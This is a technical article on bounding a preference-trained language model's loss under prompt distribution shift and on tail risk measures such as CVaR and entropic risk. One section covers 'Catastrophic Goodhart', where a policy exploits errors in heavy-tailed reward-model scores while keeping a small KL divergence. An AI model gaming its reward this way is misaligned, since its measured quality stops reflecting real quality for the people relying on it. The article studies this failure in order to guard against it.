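The sampling bounds above assume that new prompts come from the same distribution as the sampled ones. Developers often can't ensure this. They may train and test a policy on a public dataset, then deploy it to users who ask about other things, or about the same things in different proportions.

Let $\rho_0$ be the distribution of training prompts and $\rho_1$ the distribution in the new use. Write L(x) for the policy's mean loss on prompt x, averaged over its own responses, and $L_0$ and $L_1$ for the averages of L(x) over the two distributions. A policy responds to a given prompt in the same way wherever the prompt comes from. If people also judge responses by the same standards, L(x) stays fixed and only the frequencies of prompts change. The new loss is then a reweighted average over the old distribution:

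$$L_1 = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho_0}\big[w(x)\,L(x)\big], \qquad w(x) = \frac{\rho_1(x)}{\rho_0(x)}$$

The weight $w(x)$, or density ratio, is how many times more likely prompt $x$ is in the new use than under $\rho_0$. Its average over $\rho_0$ is 1, because some prompts can become more common only if others become less common.

### Two bounds on the new loss

The simplest bound replaces w(x) with its largest value, W. Since no loss is negative, this can only increase the average:

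$$L_1 \le W L_0$$

The other standard bound uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the mean of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-squares. Losses lie between 0 and 1, so L(x)² is at most L(x), and

$$L_1 \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\rho_0}[w^2]}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\rho_0}[L(x)^2]} \le C\sqrt{L_0}, \qquad C = \sqrt{1+\chi^2}$$

Here χ² is the chi-square divergence, the mean of (w − 1)² over $\rho_0$. It equals the mean of w² minus 1, because w has mean 1. The coefficient C depends on both how large the ratios get and how common the prompts with large ratios are.

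Suppose a slice makes up 0.1% of training prompts and 5% of deployed prompts, and the policy fails on 0.2% of training prompts overall. The density ratio w is 50 in the slice and 0.95/0.999, or about 0.95, elsewhere. The ratio bound is therefore 50 × 0.2% = 10%. The mean of w² is 0.001 × 50² + 0.999 × 0.951², or about 3.40. Its square root, C, is about 1.84, so the chi-square bound is 1.84 × √0.002, or about 8.3%.

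The true worst-case failure rate is about 5.1%. Failures make up 0.2% of training prompts but the slice makes up only 0.1%, so at most half of the failures can be in the slice. If the policy fails on the whole slice and on another 0.1% of prompts elsewhere, the slice adds 5 percentage points to the new failure rate and the other failures add about 0.1.

The ratio bound is higher because it ignores the size of the slice. If developers knew only that no prompt becomes more than 50 times as common, every failing prompt might do so, and 10% would be the exact worst case. (A cap of 50 on the ratio is equivalent to asking for the mean loss on the worst 2% of training prompts, the CVaR at a = 0.02.)

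The chi-square bound is instead loose because Cauchy–Schwarz is exact only when the loss is proportional to the density ratio. With this mean squared loss, proportionality would require an impossible loss of 1.21 on the slice. Applying the inequality to the deviations of w and L(x) from their means gives a slightly better bound, $L_0 + \sqrt{\chi^2 L_0(1-L_0)}$, which is 7.1% here.

Neither bound is always better. The table varies the slice's share of training prompts, keeping its deployed share at 5% and the average training failure at 0.2%.

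| Slice's share of training prompts | Largest ratio | Ratio bound | C | Chi-square bound | True worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 1.0% | 1.08 | 4.8% | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 50 | 10% | 1.84 | 8.3% | 5.1% |
| 0.01% | 500 | vacuous | 5.09 | 23% | 5.2% |
| 0.001% | 5,000 | vacuous | 15.8 | 71% | 5.2% |
| 0 | infinite | none | infinite | none | 5.2% |

In the first row, all the failures fit inside the slice, so the ratio bound is exact. As the slice gets rarer in training, the ratio bound grows in proportion to the ratio, while the chi-square bound grows only with the square root of the ratio.

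These figures also assume that developers know $L_0$ exactly. If they estimate it from 1,000 test prompts, Hoeffding's margin of 0.043 becomes 2.15 after multiplication by 50. Keeping the added uncertainty below 5 percentage points would take about 1.8 million prompts.

### The ratio bound in preference training

*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gave an early version of the ratio bound for preference training. Its theoretical algorithm evaluates each policy with a reward model chosen to score that policy low while still fitting the labels reasonably well, then picks the policy that does best. Under regularity conditions, this leads to a simple training method, regularised preference optimisation (RPO), which adds a term to the DPO loss for imitating good responses, such as the preferred responses in the dataset.

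Their Corollary 5.8 bounds how far the trained policy's expected reward falls below that of the best possible policy. With N comparisons, the bound on the original prompts shrinks as 1/√N, up to logarithmic factors. On new prompts, the bound is W times as large.

The proof compares the trained policy with one that is optimal on each prompt separately, because it needs the shortfall to be nonnegative on every prompt. If the comparison policy were instead better by 0.1 on half the prompts and worse by 0.1 on the other half, the average shortfall would be zero, and multiplying it by any W would still give zero. But a new distribution containing only the first half would have a shortfall of 0.1.

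The constants in the bound are so large that even a small shift in prompts can make it vacuous. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, δ = 0.05, the coverage coefficient is 1 (so errors on the training comparisons are not amplified), and a million representatives closely approximate the class of reward models. With N comparisons, the bound on the original prompts is then about 69/√N, plus a term for the KL divergence between the best policy and the reference policy. For 60,000 comparisons this is 0.28 before the KL term. The shift multiplies the bound by W, so any W above about 3.5 pushes it past 1 and makes it vacuous. With W = 50, it would take more than 12 million comparisons to bring the bound below 1.

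### Separating a change in prompts from a change in responses

Cauchy–Schwarz also works for quantities that can be negative, such as the errors of a reward model. Tang and colleagues use it to bound the reward shift error described earlier, where the coverage coefficient C(π) compares prompts and responses jointly. They split this coefficient into two factors:

$$C(\pi) \le C_{\text{prompt}}\,C_{\text{policy}}, \qquad C_{\text{prompt}} = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho_0}\big[w(x)^2\big]}, \qquad C_{\text{policy}} = \sup_x \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^2\right]}$$

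In this formula, $\rho_0$ is the distribution of prompts in the reward model's training data, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the policy, or mixture of policies, that produced the responses in that data. The prompt factor is C from the slice example. The policy factor is the largest value over all prompts in the training distribution.

In the earlier example, the reward model had a root-mean-square error of 0.05 on its training distribution, and a change in responses alone multiplied this by 10. If only the prompts change, with the slice growing from 0.1% to 5%, the mean error is at most 1.84 × 0.05, or about 0.09. With both changes, the bound is 0.92.

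The product can be far larger than C(π) because the policy factor uses only the worst prompt. If the policy changes this much on only 1% of training prompts, all outside the slice, C(π) is about 2.1, but the product is still 18.4. The split still helps in deciding what data to collect. Labelling responses to the new prompts reduces the prompt factor, and labelling the current policy's own responses reduces the policy factor.

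### Prompts that training never included

If a kind of prompt has probability zero under $\rho_0$ but occurs under $\rho_1$, its density ratio is infinite and neither bound applies. Both papers exclude this case by assumption. A better proof wouldn't remove this limit, because two policies could behave identically on every training prompt while one has a loss of 0 on the new kind of prompt and the other a loss of 1. No amount of data from $\rho_0$ would distinguish them.

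Developers can still bound the average loss if they know that such prompts are uncommon in the new use. For any threshold V, let p be the share of new prompts with a density ratio above V. Assuming the worst loss on all of those prompts and applying the ratio bound to the rest gives

$$L_1 \le V L_0 + p$$

With V = 0.951 and p = 0.05, the bound gives 5.2% in the slice example, close to the true worst case, and does the same in the last three rows of the table. It reaches this value by treating the slice as a total failure, so it provides no reassurance about the slice.

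A useful guarantee for the new kind of prompt requires an assumption that connects such prompts to those in the training data. The coverage coefficient of Liu and colleagues allows for such assumptions. It is the largest ratio, over reward models in a chosen class, of mean error on the target prompts and responses to root-mean-square error on the training comparisons. The coefficient is never larger than the density ratio, and it can be finite when the density ratio is infinite.

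For example, suppose the training data contain equal numbers of English questions about cooking, English questions about medicine and Portuguese questions about cooking. All the new prompts are Portuguese questions about medicine. Assume that the reward model's error, e, in the difference between two responses is the sum of a part that depends on the topic and a part that depends on the language. Then

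$$e(\text{medicine, Portuguese}) = e(\text{medicine, English}) + e(\text{cooking, Portuguese}) - e(\text{cooking, English})$$

By Cauchy–Schwarz, the error on the new prompts is at most three times the root-mean-square error on the training data. A training error of 0.05 therefore guarantees an error of at most 0.15 on the new prompts, even though the density ratio is infinite. If Portuguese speakers have distinctive preferences about medical advice in particular, the error is no longer a simple sum and the guarantee no longer applies. Nobody could detect this from the training data, which contain no medical questions from Portuguese speakers.

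Shared features play the same role in larger models. A standard reward model applies a linear function to the language model's last hidden representation of a prompt and response (*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, 2025). If that representation stayed fixed, errors on new prompts would be bounded whenever the prompts' features were combinations of features that vary in the training data. This is close to Li and colleagues' feature coverage condition. But developers usually train the representation too, and a new prompt may have relevant features that the representation leaves out.

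The training method affects how far developers can use such structure. RLHF can generate responses to prompts that have no labels and score them with the reward model, while DPO trains only on prompts in the preference dataset. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) argues that DPO is therefore more vulnerable when the dataset has limited coverage. RLHF's advantage depends on the reward model being accurate on the unlabelled prompts, which is uncertain. Tang and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving as evidence that reward models can be unreliable outside their training distribution.

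### Estimating density ratios between prompt sets

Free-form prompts rarely repeat word for word, so developers can't estimate density ratios by counting individual prompts, but they can count the prompts in each slice. If 60 of 60,000 training prompts and 40 of 800 deployed prompts belong to a slice, the estimated ratio is 50, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 34 to 74. For a slice that makes up 0.001% of the training distribution, a sample of 60,000 would contain no examples about 55% of the time, and the estimated ratio would then be infinite.

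The ratio for a slice is an average over the prompts in it, so grouping prompts can hide a shift but cannot create one. For example, medical questions might make up 10% of both datasets, giving a ratio of 1, while questions about children's doses rise from 0.1% to 5%. Developers who calculated W and C from the slice of all medical questions would underestimate both.

Another way to estimate the density ratio is to train a classifier to predict which dataset a prompt came from. With equal numbers of prompts from each dataset, an ideal classifier's odds that a prompt came from the new one equal the density ratio. Real classifiers only approximate these odds, and they have the least data where one dataset has few prompts, which is also where the ratio is most extreme.

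Without further assumptions, no finite sample can show that the largest ratio of deployment probability to training probability is finite, because the sample may miss a rare kind of prompt that is absent from training. If such prompts make up one in 10,000 at deployment and the loss is between 0 and 1, they can add at most 0.0001 to the average loss, but missing them could matter a great deal for a guarantee about the worst prompts.

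Liu and colleagues checked the overlap between their training prompts and two benchmarks by turning each prompt into a vector of 1,536 numbers with an OpenAI embedding model. They plotted all the prompts along the two main axes of the training vectors and concluded that the bounded-ratio condition approximately held. This is weak evidence, because prompts that overlap on two axes may be separate on the other 1,534. The axes also came from the training prompts alone, so they could miss the directions in which the benchmarks differ most. The plots also don't give a value for W.

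### Tests on held-out kinds of prompts

In the same 2024 paper, the benefits of preference training carried over to two benchmarks. Liu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models, a Mistral model on UltraFeedback, which has about 60,000 prompts, and a Gemma model on a smaller mixture. GPT-4 preferred the RPO-trained Mistral model to its reference model 79% of the time on held-out UltraFeedback prompts and 84% of the time on MT-Bench, a benchmark of 160 questions in eight domains. The Gemma model's win rate was 72% on held-out prompts from its training mixture and 80% on AlpacaEval 2.0, which has 805 questions.

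RPO's advantage over DPO was much smaller, with win rates between 52% and 58% across these four tests. The held-out comparisons used 150 prompts for each model, so their standard error is about 4 percentage points. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the Gemma model scored 45.3% after DPO and 49.9% after a variant of RPO, against 45.4% for the reference model. These results support RPO as a training method but don't test Corollary 5.8, since the paper didn't estimate a density ratio or compare the measured shortfall with the bound.

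Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) test a change in prompts more directly in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*. They used five preference methods to train Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B on one domain, then tested the models on another. For summarisation, they trained on Reddit posts and tested on news articles. For question answering, they trained on engineering questions and tested on cooking questions. For safety, they trained on prompts about cybercrime and tested on prompts about violence and physical harm, with no overlap between the categories.

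The paper reports the gap between scores on the two domains. That gap reflects both training and any earlier difference in difficulty, so the table compares each trained model with its untuned base model. Scores for summarisation and question answering are the percentage of responses that GPT-5-nano preferred to a human-written reference. Safety scores are the percentage of responses that OpenAI's moderation system did not flag. KTO learns from single responses marked as desirable or undesirable, and ORPO adds a preference term to ordinary training on the preferred response.

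| Task and model | Method | Training domain, before and after | New domain, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation, Llama | KTO | 45.0 → 81.1 (+36.1) | 16.0 → 51.1 (+35.1) |
| Summarisation, Llama | ORPO | 45.0 → 61.0 (+16.0) | 16.0 → 35.3 (+19.3) |
| Question answering, Llama | DPO | 54.6 → 64.0 (+9.4) | 61.4 → 62.0 (+0.6) |
| Safety, OLMo | KTO | 35.9 → 65.7 (+29.8) | 48.2 → 61.6 (+13.3) |

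The final gap between the training domain and a new domain doesn't show how much of the improvement from training carried over. For summarisation with KTO, the final gap is 30 points, but the base model already had a gap of 29 points, and nearly all the improvement carried over. For question answering, the final gap is only 2 points, yet the new domain gained almost nothing from training. The gains in both tasks include an initial stage of supervised fine-tuning on the training domain, so preference training accounts for only part of them.

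The safety result is the closest to an infinite density ratio, because the researchers excluded the test categories from the training data. A ratio or chi-square bound would give no guarantee here, but the model still improved on the new categories by a little under half as much as on the old one. Some of what it learned about cybercrime evidently also applied to violence. An average over these categories cannot show whether the model improved on the most dangerous prompts in them.

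Karouzos and colleagues also tried adding examples from the new domain to the supervised stage, but no preference labels for it. For ORPO on summarisation, this raised the score on news articles from 35.3 to 57.0 and left the Reddit score at about 61. The gap between domains can also shrink because the policy gets worse on the original domain. For KTO, it fell from 30 points to 5.5, mainly because the Reddit score dropped from 81.1 to 60.9, while the news score rose by only about 4 points.

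Larger gains came from synthetic preference data for the new domain. A larger model wrote a response to each prompt, and the researchers labelled it better than the human-written reference. A model trained on these labels with KTO scored 83.0 on news summaries. Part of this gain may have come from the labels' similarity to the test, which also rewarded responses that beat the human reference. Training on these labels also made the trained model's responses less varied.

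## What does "the tail" refer to?

All the bounds so far limit an average loss. To focus on bad outcomes, researchers replace the average with a risk measure, which gives larger losses more weight. They often say these measures describe "the tail", but in work on preference training the term can refer to the worst prompts, the worst responses to a single prompt, the opponents or annotators against whom a response does worst, or the far end of a heavy-tailed reward distribution. A policy can do well on one of these and badly on another.

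### Risk measures on a list of ten losses

Suppose ten equally likely cases have losses of 0.9, 0.4, 0.2 and seven zeros. The mean loss is 0.15.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at tail fraction a is the mean loss over the worst fraction a of cases. If the three largest losses among ten cases are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, CVaR is 0.9 at a = 0.1 and 0.65 at a = 0.2. At a = 0.25, the tail contains two and a half cases, so the third loss gets half weight and CVaR is (0.9 + 0.4 + 0.1)/2.5 = 0.56. At a = 1, CVaR is the mean loss over all cases.

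The standard way to calculate it is a formula that Rockafellar and Uryasev published in 2000. For a loss Z,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_a(Z) = \min_{c}\Big\{c + \frac{1}{a}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Z-c)_+\big]\Big\}$$

A small increase in c raises the first term by the same amount and lowers the second by that amount times the share of losses above c, divided by a. As c rises from a low value, the total therefore falls while that share is greater than a and rises once it is smaller. The minimum is at the threshold where the worst fraction a of losses begins, which researchers call the value at risk. For a = 0.25 the threshold is 0.2, and the formula gives 0.2 + 4 × 0.09 = 0.56.

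Because the formula uses only ordinary averages, developers can adjust c and the policy together during training. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a separate network to predict the threshold from the prompt and the tail fraction.

A common shortcut is to average all losses above the threshold. Lee, Park and Shin (2020), in *Learning Bounds for Risk-sensitive Learning*, use this definition but note that it holds only for continuous losses. For the list above, the shortcut gives 0.65 at a = 0.25 instead of 0.56. The error is larger for pass/fail losses. If a policy fails with probability p, its CVaR is p/a, capped at 1, but the shortcut gives 1 however small p is.

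Entropic risk has no threshold. It is

$$\frac{1}{\gamma}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\gamma Z}\big]$$

and equals 0.20 on the list at γ = 1, 0.47 at γ = 5 and 0.78 at γ = 20. It approaches the mean as γ goes to zero and the largest loss, 0.9, as γ grows.

Both measures belong to a family called optimised certainty equivalents, which Ben-Tal and Teboulle introduced. Each member replaces the second term of the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula with the average of some function φ:

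$$\min_{c}\big\{c + \mathbb{E}[\varphi(Z-c)]\big\}$$

The function must be convex, never decrease, and equal 0 at 0. At 0 it must also have either slope 1 or a kink, with slope below 1 on the left and above 1 on the right. Lee and colleagues point out that the result is the mean loss plus a penalty for deviations from the best choice of c.

| Measure | φ(t) | Value on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | t | 0.15 |
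| Mean plus variance | t + t² | 0.23 |
| Entropic risk, γ = 5 | (e⁵ᵗ − 1)/5 | 0.47 |
| CVaR, a = 0.25 | 4t if t is positive, otherwise 0 | 0.56 |

Putting a large weight on the variance breaks the rule that φ never decreases, so a worse policy can score better. Suppose a policy has a loss of 1 on 10% of cases and 0 on the rest. Its mean plus ten times its variance is 1.0. Raising the loss on the other 90% to 0.5 lowers this to about 0.78. CVaR and entropic risk never decrease when losses increase.

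### Two meanings of α

Papers define the level of a CVaR differently. In *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) and *Distributional Portfolio Optimization (DPO)* (2026), a finance paper unrelated to direct preference optimization, the level α is the tail fraction. In *On the Dual Representation of Coherent Risk Measures* (2015), α is one minus the tail fraction. The level is also one minus the tail fraction in *Conditional Value-at-Risk Constraint and Loss Aversion Utility Functions* (2009), which calls it p, and in *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (2026), which calls it β.

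Confusing the two conventions can greatly change a result. On the list of ten losses, α = 0.9 gives a CVaR of 0.17 if α is the tail fraction and 0.9 if α is the confidence level. A reader can tell which convention a paper uses from the factor in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, which is 1/α in the first case and 1/(1 − α) in the second.

In papers that use rewards instead of losses, "the tail" is the lower tail rather than the upper one. If the reward is one minus the loss, the lower-tail CVaR of the reward is one minus the upper-tail CVaR of the loss.

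### The worst prompts and the worst responses

Suppose a deployed policy can receive 100 different prompts, all equally likely. A failure has a loss of 1, and any other response has a loss of 0. Policy A always fails on one prompt and never on the others. Policy B fails 1% of the time on each prompt.

| Quantity, with a = 0.01 | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| CVaR over prompts | 1 | 0.01 |
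| Average over prompts of CVaR over responses | 0.01 | 1 |
| CVaR over all prompt–response pairs | 1 | 1 |

CVaR over prompts averages L(x), the mean loss of the policy's responses to prompt x, over the worst prompts. Policy B has the same L(x) for every prompt, so its worst prompt is no worse than the rest. CVaR over responses averages the loss over the worst 1% of responses to each prompt. For policy B these are all failures, whereas policy A has failures on only one prompt in 100. CVaR over all prompt–response pairs pooled together is the same for both policies, because with pass/fail losses it depends only on the overall failure rate, which they share.

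The difference matters to users. Someone who gets a bad response from policy B can ask again and will almost certainly get a good one, but asking again doesn't help with the prompt that policy A fails on. A test that used a new prompt for every response would not show this difference. About 1% of prompts would fail under either policy, and policy B's measured CVaR over prompts would be far above its true value of 0.01.

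Liu, Wu and colleagues train for the third quantity in the table, which they take from an earlier method, risk-averse RLHF. This objective suits applications where any user might receive a rare harmful response, but policy A would score as almost harmless under it. They also score each response by its reward minus the KL penalty, β log(π/π_ref). With β = 0.05, a response with a reward of 0.9 and a log ratio of 20 scores −0.1, while one with a reward of 0.3 and a log ratio of 2 scores 0.2. The tail can therefore include good responses that the reference policy rarely gives.

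Horwitz and colleagues apply risk measures to prompts and responses in a different sense. Their loss is the IPO error, which measures how far the policy's log ratios are from their target. The worst prompts are therefore those where the policy fits the preferences least well, which may not be the most harmful ones. They show that giving these prompts more weight changes only which prompts training prioritises, not the best policy for each prompt, so it helps only if the model can't reach the best policy on every prompt at once. Their risk measure for responses applies to the pairs sampled for training and doesn't change the target either.

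### The worst opponents and annotators

A response can also do badly against particular opponents or with particular annotators. The loss is then the probability that an annotator prefers the other response. Applying a risk measure over opponents or annotators changes the policy that training aims for.

When both opponents and annotators vary, the order of the calculation matters. Suppose there are two equally likely opponents and two equally large groups of annotators. The first group always prefers the first opponent to the policy's response and never prefers the second opponent, while the second group has the reverse preferences. Taking the worse opponent for each group gives a loss of 1 for both groups, so the average is 1. Averaging over the groups first gives a loss of 0.5 against each opponent, so the worse of the two is 0.5. Horwitz and colleagues claim in their appendix that the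 order makes no difference if one of the two steps is an ordinary average, but this example contradicts that.

### Heavy-tailed rewards

In statistics, "tail" also describes how quickly extreme values become rare. A reward distribution has a heavy upper tail if the probability of a reward above $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential $e^{-st}$. The concern here is rewards that are too high, because a reward model's scores usually have no upper limit and an extremely high score may be badly wrong.

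Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a KL penalty need not prevent a policy from exploiting such scores. If rewards are heavy-tailed under the reference policy, there are policies with an arbitrarily high mean reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence. To construct one, give the responses with rewards above t a total probability of m/t. They then contribute at least m to the mean reward. If their probability under the reference policy was q, the KL divergence is about

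$$\frac{m}{t}\,\log\frac{m/t}{q}$$

Suppose q is $e^{-\sqrt t}$, which gives the reference policy a mean reward of 2. With m = 10 and t = 1,000,000, the new policy produces these extreme responses once in 100,000 times. Its mean reward is about 12, but the KL divergence is only 0.01. If the tail were light, with q equal to $e^{-t}$, a similar gain would require a divergence of about 10.

If the extreme scores come from errors in the reward model, the policy's true quality can stay at the level of the reference policy however high its measured reward goes. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

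A reward between 0 and 1 can't have a heavy tail. By Pinsker's inequality, a KL divergence of 0.01 can change its mean by at most about 0.07. However, a bounded reward can still be inaccurate.

In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose replacing the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence of order above 1, which penalises large probability ratios more. At order 2 it equals log(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-square divergence between the two policies' response distributions. In the example with a KL divergence of 0.01, the order-2 Rényi divergence is about 977.

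Their bound assumes that rewards on a prompt have a tail parameter θ and a scale S, meaning that the mean of $\exp\big((|r-\bar r|/S)^\theta\big)$ under the reference policy is at most 2, where $\bar r$ is the mean reward. Tails are heavy when θ is below 1. For any policy with Rényi divergence D from the reference policy, the mean reward then rises by at most

$$S\Big(2^{1/\theta}\,(D + c)^{1/\theta} + 2\Big)$$

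where c depends on θ and the order of the divergence. This rules out unlimited growth in the reward, but it doesn't show that a small divergence means a small change. With θ = 0.5 and order 2, c is at least 1.3, so the bound is at least 8.9S even when the two policies are identical.

For small divergences, Cauchy–Schwarz gives a more useful bound at order 2. The mean reward can rise by at most √χ² times the reward's standard deviation under the reference policy. In the example, the standard deviation is about 4.5, so an order-2 divergence of 0.01 allows a rise of at most about 0.45. For large divergences, Zhang and colleagues' bound is better, because it grows as a power of D while the Cauchy–Schwarz bound grows exponentially.

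They also show that the mean reward from best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score, grows no faster than $(\log n)^{1/\theta}$. With the same heavy-tailed rewards as before, the expected highest score is about 29 for n = 100 and 97 for n = 10,000. The bound applies to the reward model's scores, so it doesn't show that the chosen response is better.

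Evidence that reward models have heavy tails in ordinary use is weak. Kwa and colleagues used Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, to score 16,000 responses from a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model, and found that the scores were approximately normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in mean reward, at a KL divergence of 13.35.

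Zhang and colleagues therefore created heavy tails artificially by raising the size of each score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and keeping its sign. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on these scores and judged it with a stronger reward model. The scores from the stronger model rose and then collapsed with a KL penalty, but stayed much more stable with Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10. The same pattern appeared when they trained a policy to find nonsensical token sequences that a reward model scores highly. Both experiments used the same penalty coefficient for every divergence. Since a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than the KL divergence, some of the stability may come from a larger penalty.

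### CVaR as a guarantee for changed prompts

The link between CVaR and a cap on the density ratio, mentioned earlier for a = 0.02, holds for any tail fraction. CVaR over prompts is the worst mean loss over all distributions whose density ratio to the original is at most 1/a:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_a(L) = \max\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho_0}\big[w(x)L(x)\big] \;:\; 0\le w(x)\le \tfrac1a,\;\; \mathbb{E}_{\rho_0}[w]=1\Big\}$$

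The proof has two steps. For any allowed w and any number c,

$$\mathbb{E}[wL] = c + \mathbb{E}[w(L-c)] \le c + \frac1a\,\mathbb{E}\big[(L-c)_+\big]$$

The equality holds because w has mean 1, and the inequality holds because w lies between 0 and 1/a. Minimising over c turns the right-hand side into CVaR, so no allowed distribution has a mean loss above CVaR. The mean loss equals CVaR when w is 1/a on prompts with losses above the threshold, 0 on those below it, and an intermediate value at the threshold that makes the mean of w equal 1.

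If the ten losses belong to ten prompts and a = 0.25, the weights are 4, 4, 2 and seven zeros. The reweighted mean is (3.6 + 1.6 + 0.4)/10 = 0.56, as before. The ratio bound for a largest ratio of 4 is 4 × 0.15 = 0.6. CVaR is never higher than the ratio bound, but calculating it requires the distribution of losses, not just their mean.

Restricting the prompts to a slice with share s of the original distribution multiplies the probability of each prompt in it by 1/s. If s is at least a, this change is allowed, so the mean loss on the slice is at most $\mathrm{CVaR}_a$. For example, if CVaR over prompts is 0.2 at a = 0.05, the mean loss is at most 0.2 on every group that makes up at least 5% of prompts, such as medical questions or questions in Portuguese, even if nobody has identified the group.

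The same argument applies to prompt–response pairs, where the reweighting can change both the prompts and the responses to each prompt. So in the table for policies A and B, the values in the last row are at least as high as those in the two rows above it. A low CVaR over pairs therefore rules out both kinds of failure.

Entropic risk over prompts gives a different guarantee that doesn't require a cap on the density ratio. For any new prompt distribution, Jensen's inequality implies that the mean loss is at most the entropic risk plus 1/γ times the KL divergence of the new distribution from the old. For a slice with share s, that divergence is log(1/s). With γ = 5, the bound for any 20% slice of the list of ten losses is 0.47 + 0.32 = 0.79, compared with 0.65 from CVaR at a = 0.2. One value of γ covers slices of every size, but the bound becomes vacuous for very small slices.

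### What CVaR over prompts leaves out

For a slice with a share s smaller than a, CVaR gives a weaker bound. If we add other prompts to the slice until the group makes up a fraction a of all prompts, the group's mean loss is at most $\mathrm{CVaR}_a$, so the slice's mean loss is at most a/s times $\mathrm{CVaR}_a$. If CVaR is 0.2 at a = 0.05, the bound is 0.5 for a slice of 2% and vacuous for a slice of 1% or less.

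Shares refer to the original distribution, so CVaR, like the density-ratio bounds, gives no guarantee for a kind of prompt that never occurs there.

CVaR also reflects severity only to the extent that the loss does. Suppose a policy is rude on 5% of prompts and gives instructions for making a poison on another 0.01%, and both count as a loss of 1. CVaR at a = 0.05 is then 1, and removing every dangerous response would leave it at 1. If the loss for rudeness were lowered to 0.1, removing the dangerous responses would still reduce CVaR at a = 0.05 only from 0.102 to 0.100, but at a = 0.0001 it would reduce CVaR from 1 to 0.1.

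## How does a guarantee weaken further into the tail?

A sample of prompts contains less information about the worst cases than about the average, because few of the prompts are in the tail. Of 1,000 prompts, 100 are in the worst tenth and only 10 in the worst hundredth. How much this weakens the guarantee depends on the risk measure, the inequality behind the bound, and whether anyone used the same prompts to choose the policy.

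The simplest case is a single policy, fixed before anyone draws the test prompts. Let Z be its loss on a random prompt. The results below concern CVaR over prompt–response pairs if Z is the loss of one sampled response, or CVaR over prompts if Z is the policy's exact mean loss on the prompt.

### The factors 1/a and (e^γ − 1)/γ

CVaR depends on the loss only through the probabilities P(Z > z) of exceeding each level z. For losses between 0 and 1,

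$$\mathrm{CVaR}_a(Z) = \int_0^1 \min\Big\{1,\ \frac{P(Z>z)}{a}\Big\}\,dz$$

*Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Bastani, Shen and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this formula for rewards, using the lower tail. For the earlier list of ten losses (0.9, 0.4, 0.2 and seven zeros) with a = 0.25, the integrand is 1 up to 0.2, then 0.8 up to 0.4, then 0.4 up to 0.9. The integral is 0.2 + 0.16 + 0.2 = 0.56, as before.

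Developers can estimate P(Z > z) by the share of sampled prompts with a loss above z. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ, this share is within

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true probability at every level z simultaneously. This is the same margin that Hoeffding's inequality gives for the mean alone, 0.043 for 1,000 prompts at 95% confidence. An error of at most ε in P(Z > z) changes the integrand by at most ε/a, and the integral has length 1, so the error in CVaR is at most ε/a.

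Entropic risk has a similar derivation. The average inside its logarithm is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\gamma Z}\big] = 1 + \int_0^1 \gamma e^{\gamma z}\,P(Z>z)\,dz$$

so an error of ε in the probabilities changes it by at most ε(e^γ − 1). Since this average is at least 1, where the logarithm has a slope of at most 1, the error in entropic risk is at most ε(e^γ − 1)/γ.

| Risk measure | Factor on ε | Margin with 1,000 prompts | Prompts needed for a margin of 0.05 |
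|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (CVaR at a = 1) | 1 | 0.04 | 740 |
| CVaR, a = 0.25 | 4 | 0.17 | 11,800 |
| CVaR, a = 0.1 | 10 | 0.43 | 73,800 |
| CVaR, a = 0.01 | 100 | 4.3 (vacuous) | 7.4 million |
| Entropic risk, γ = 1 | 1.7 | 0.07 | 2,200 |
| Entropic risk, γ = 2 | 3.2 | 0.14 | 7,500 |
| Entropic risk, γ = 5 | 29 | 1.3 (vacuous) | 641,000 |

Halving the tail fraction doubles the margin, so keeping the same precision takes four times as many prompts. For entropic risk, the factor grows almost exponentially in γ.

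The entropic figures are more pessimistic than they need to be at large γ, because the logarithm is much flatter when the average inside it is large. Developers can get a tighter limit by adding the error of ε(e^γ − 1) to the measured average before taking the logarithm. Suppose 1,000 prompts have losses in the same proportions as the list of ten. At γ = 5, the measured entropic risk is then 0.47 and its upper limit is 0.57, a margin of about 0.09. Even if every measured loss were zero, the upper limit would be 0.40.

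### A sharper rate for CVaR

The factor 1/a is also pessimistic, as pass/fail losses show. If a policy fails with probability p, and p is less than a, its CVaR is p/a. The measured failure rate has a standard deviation of about √(p/n), which is at most √(a/n), so the measured CVaR has a standard deviation of at most 1/√(an). The bound ε/a is larger because Hoeffding's margin allows for losses that vary as much as fair coin flips, and rare failures vary much less.

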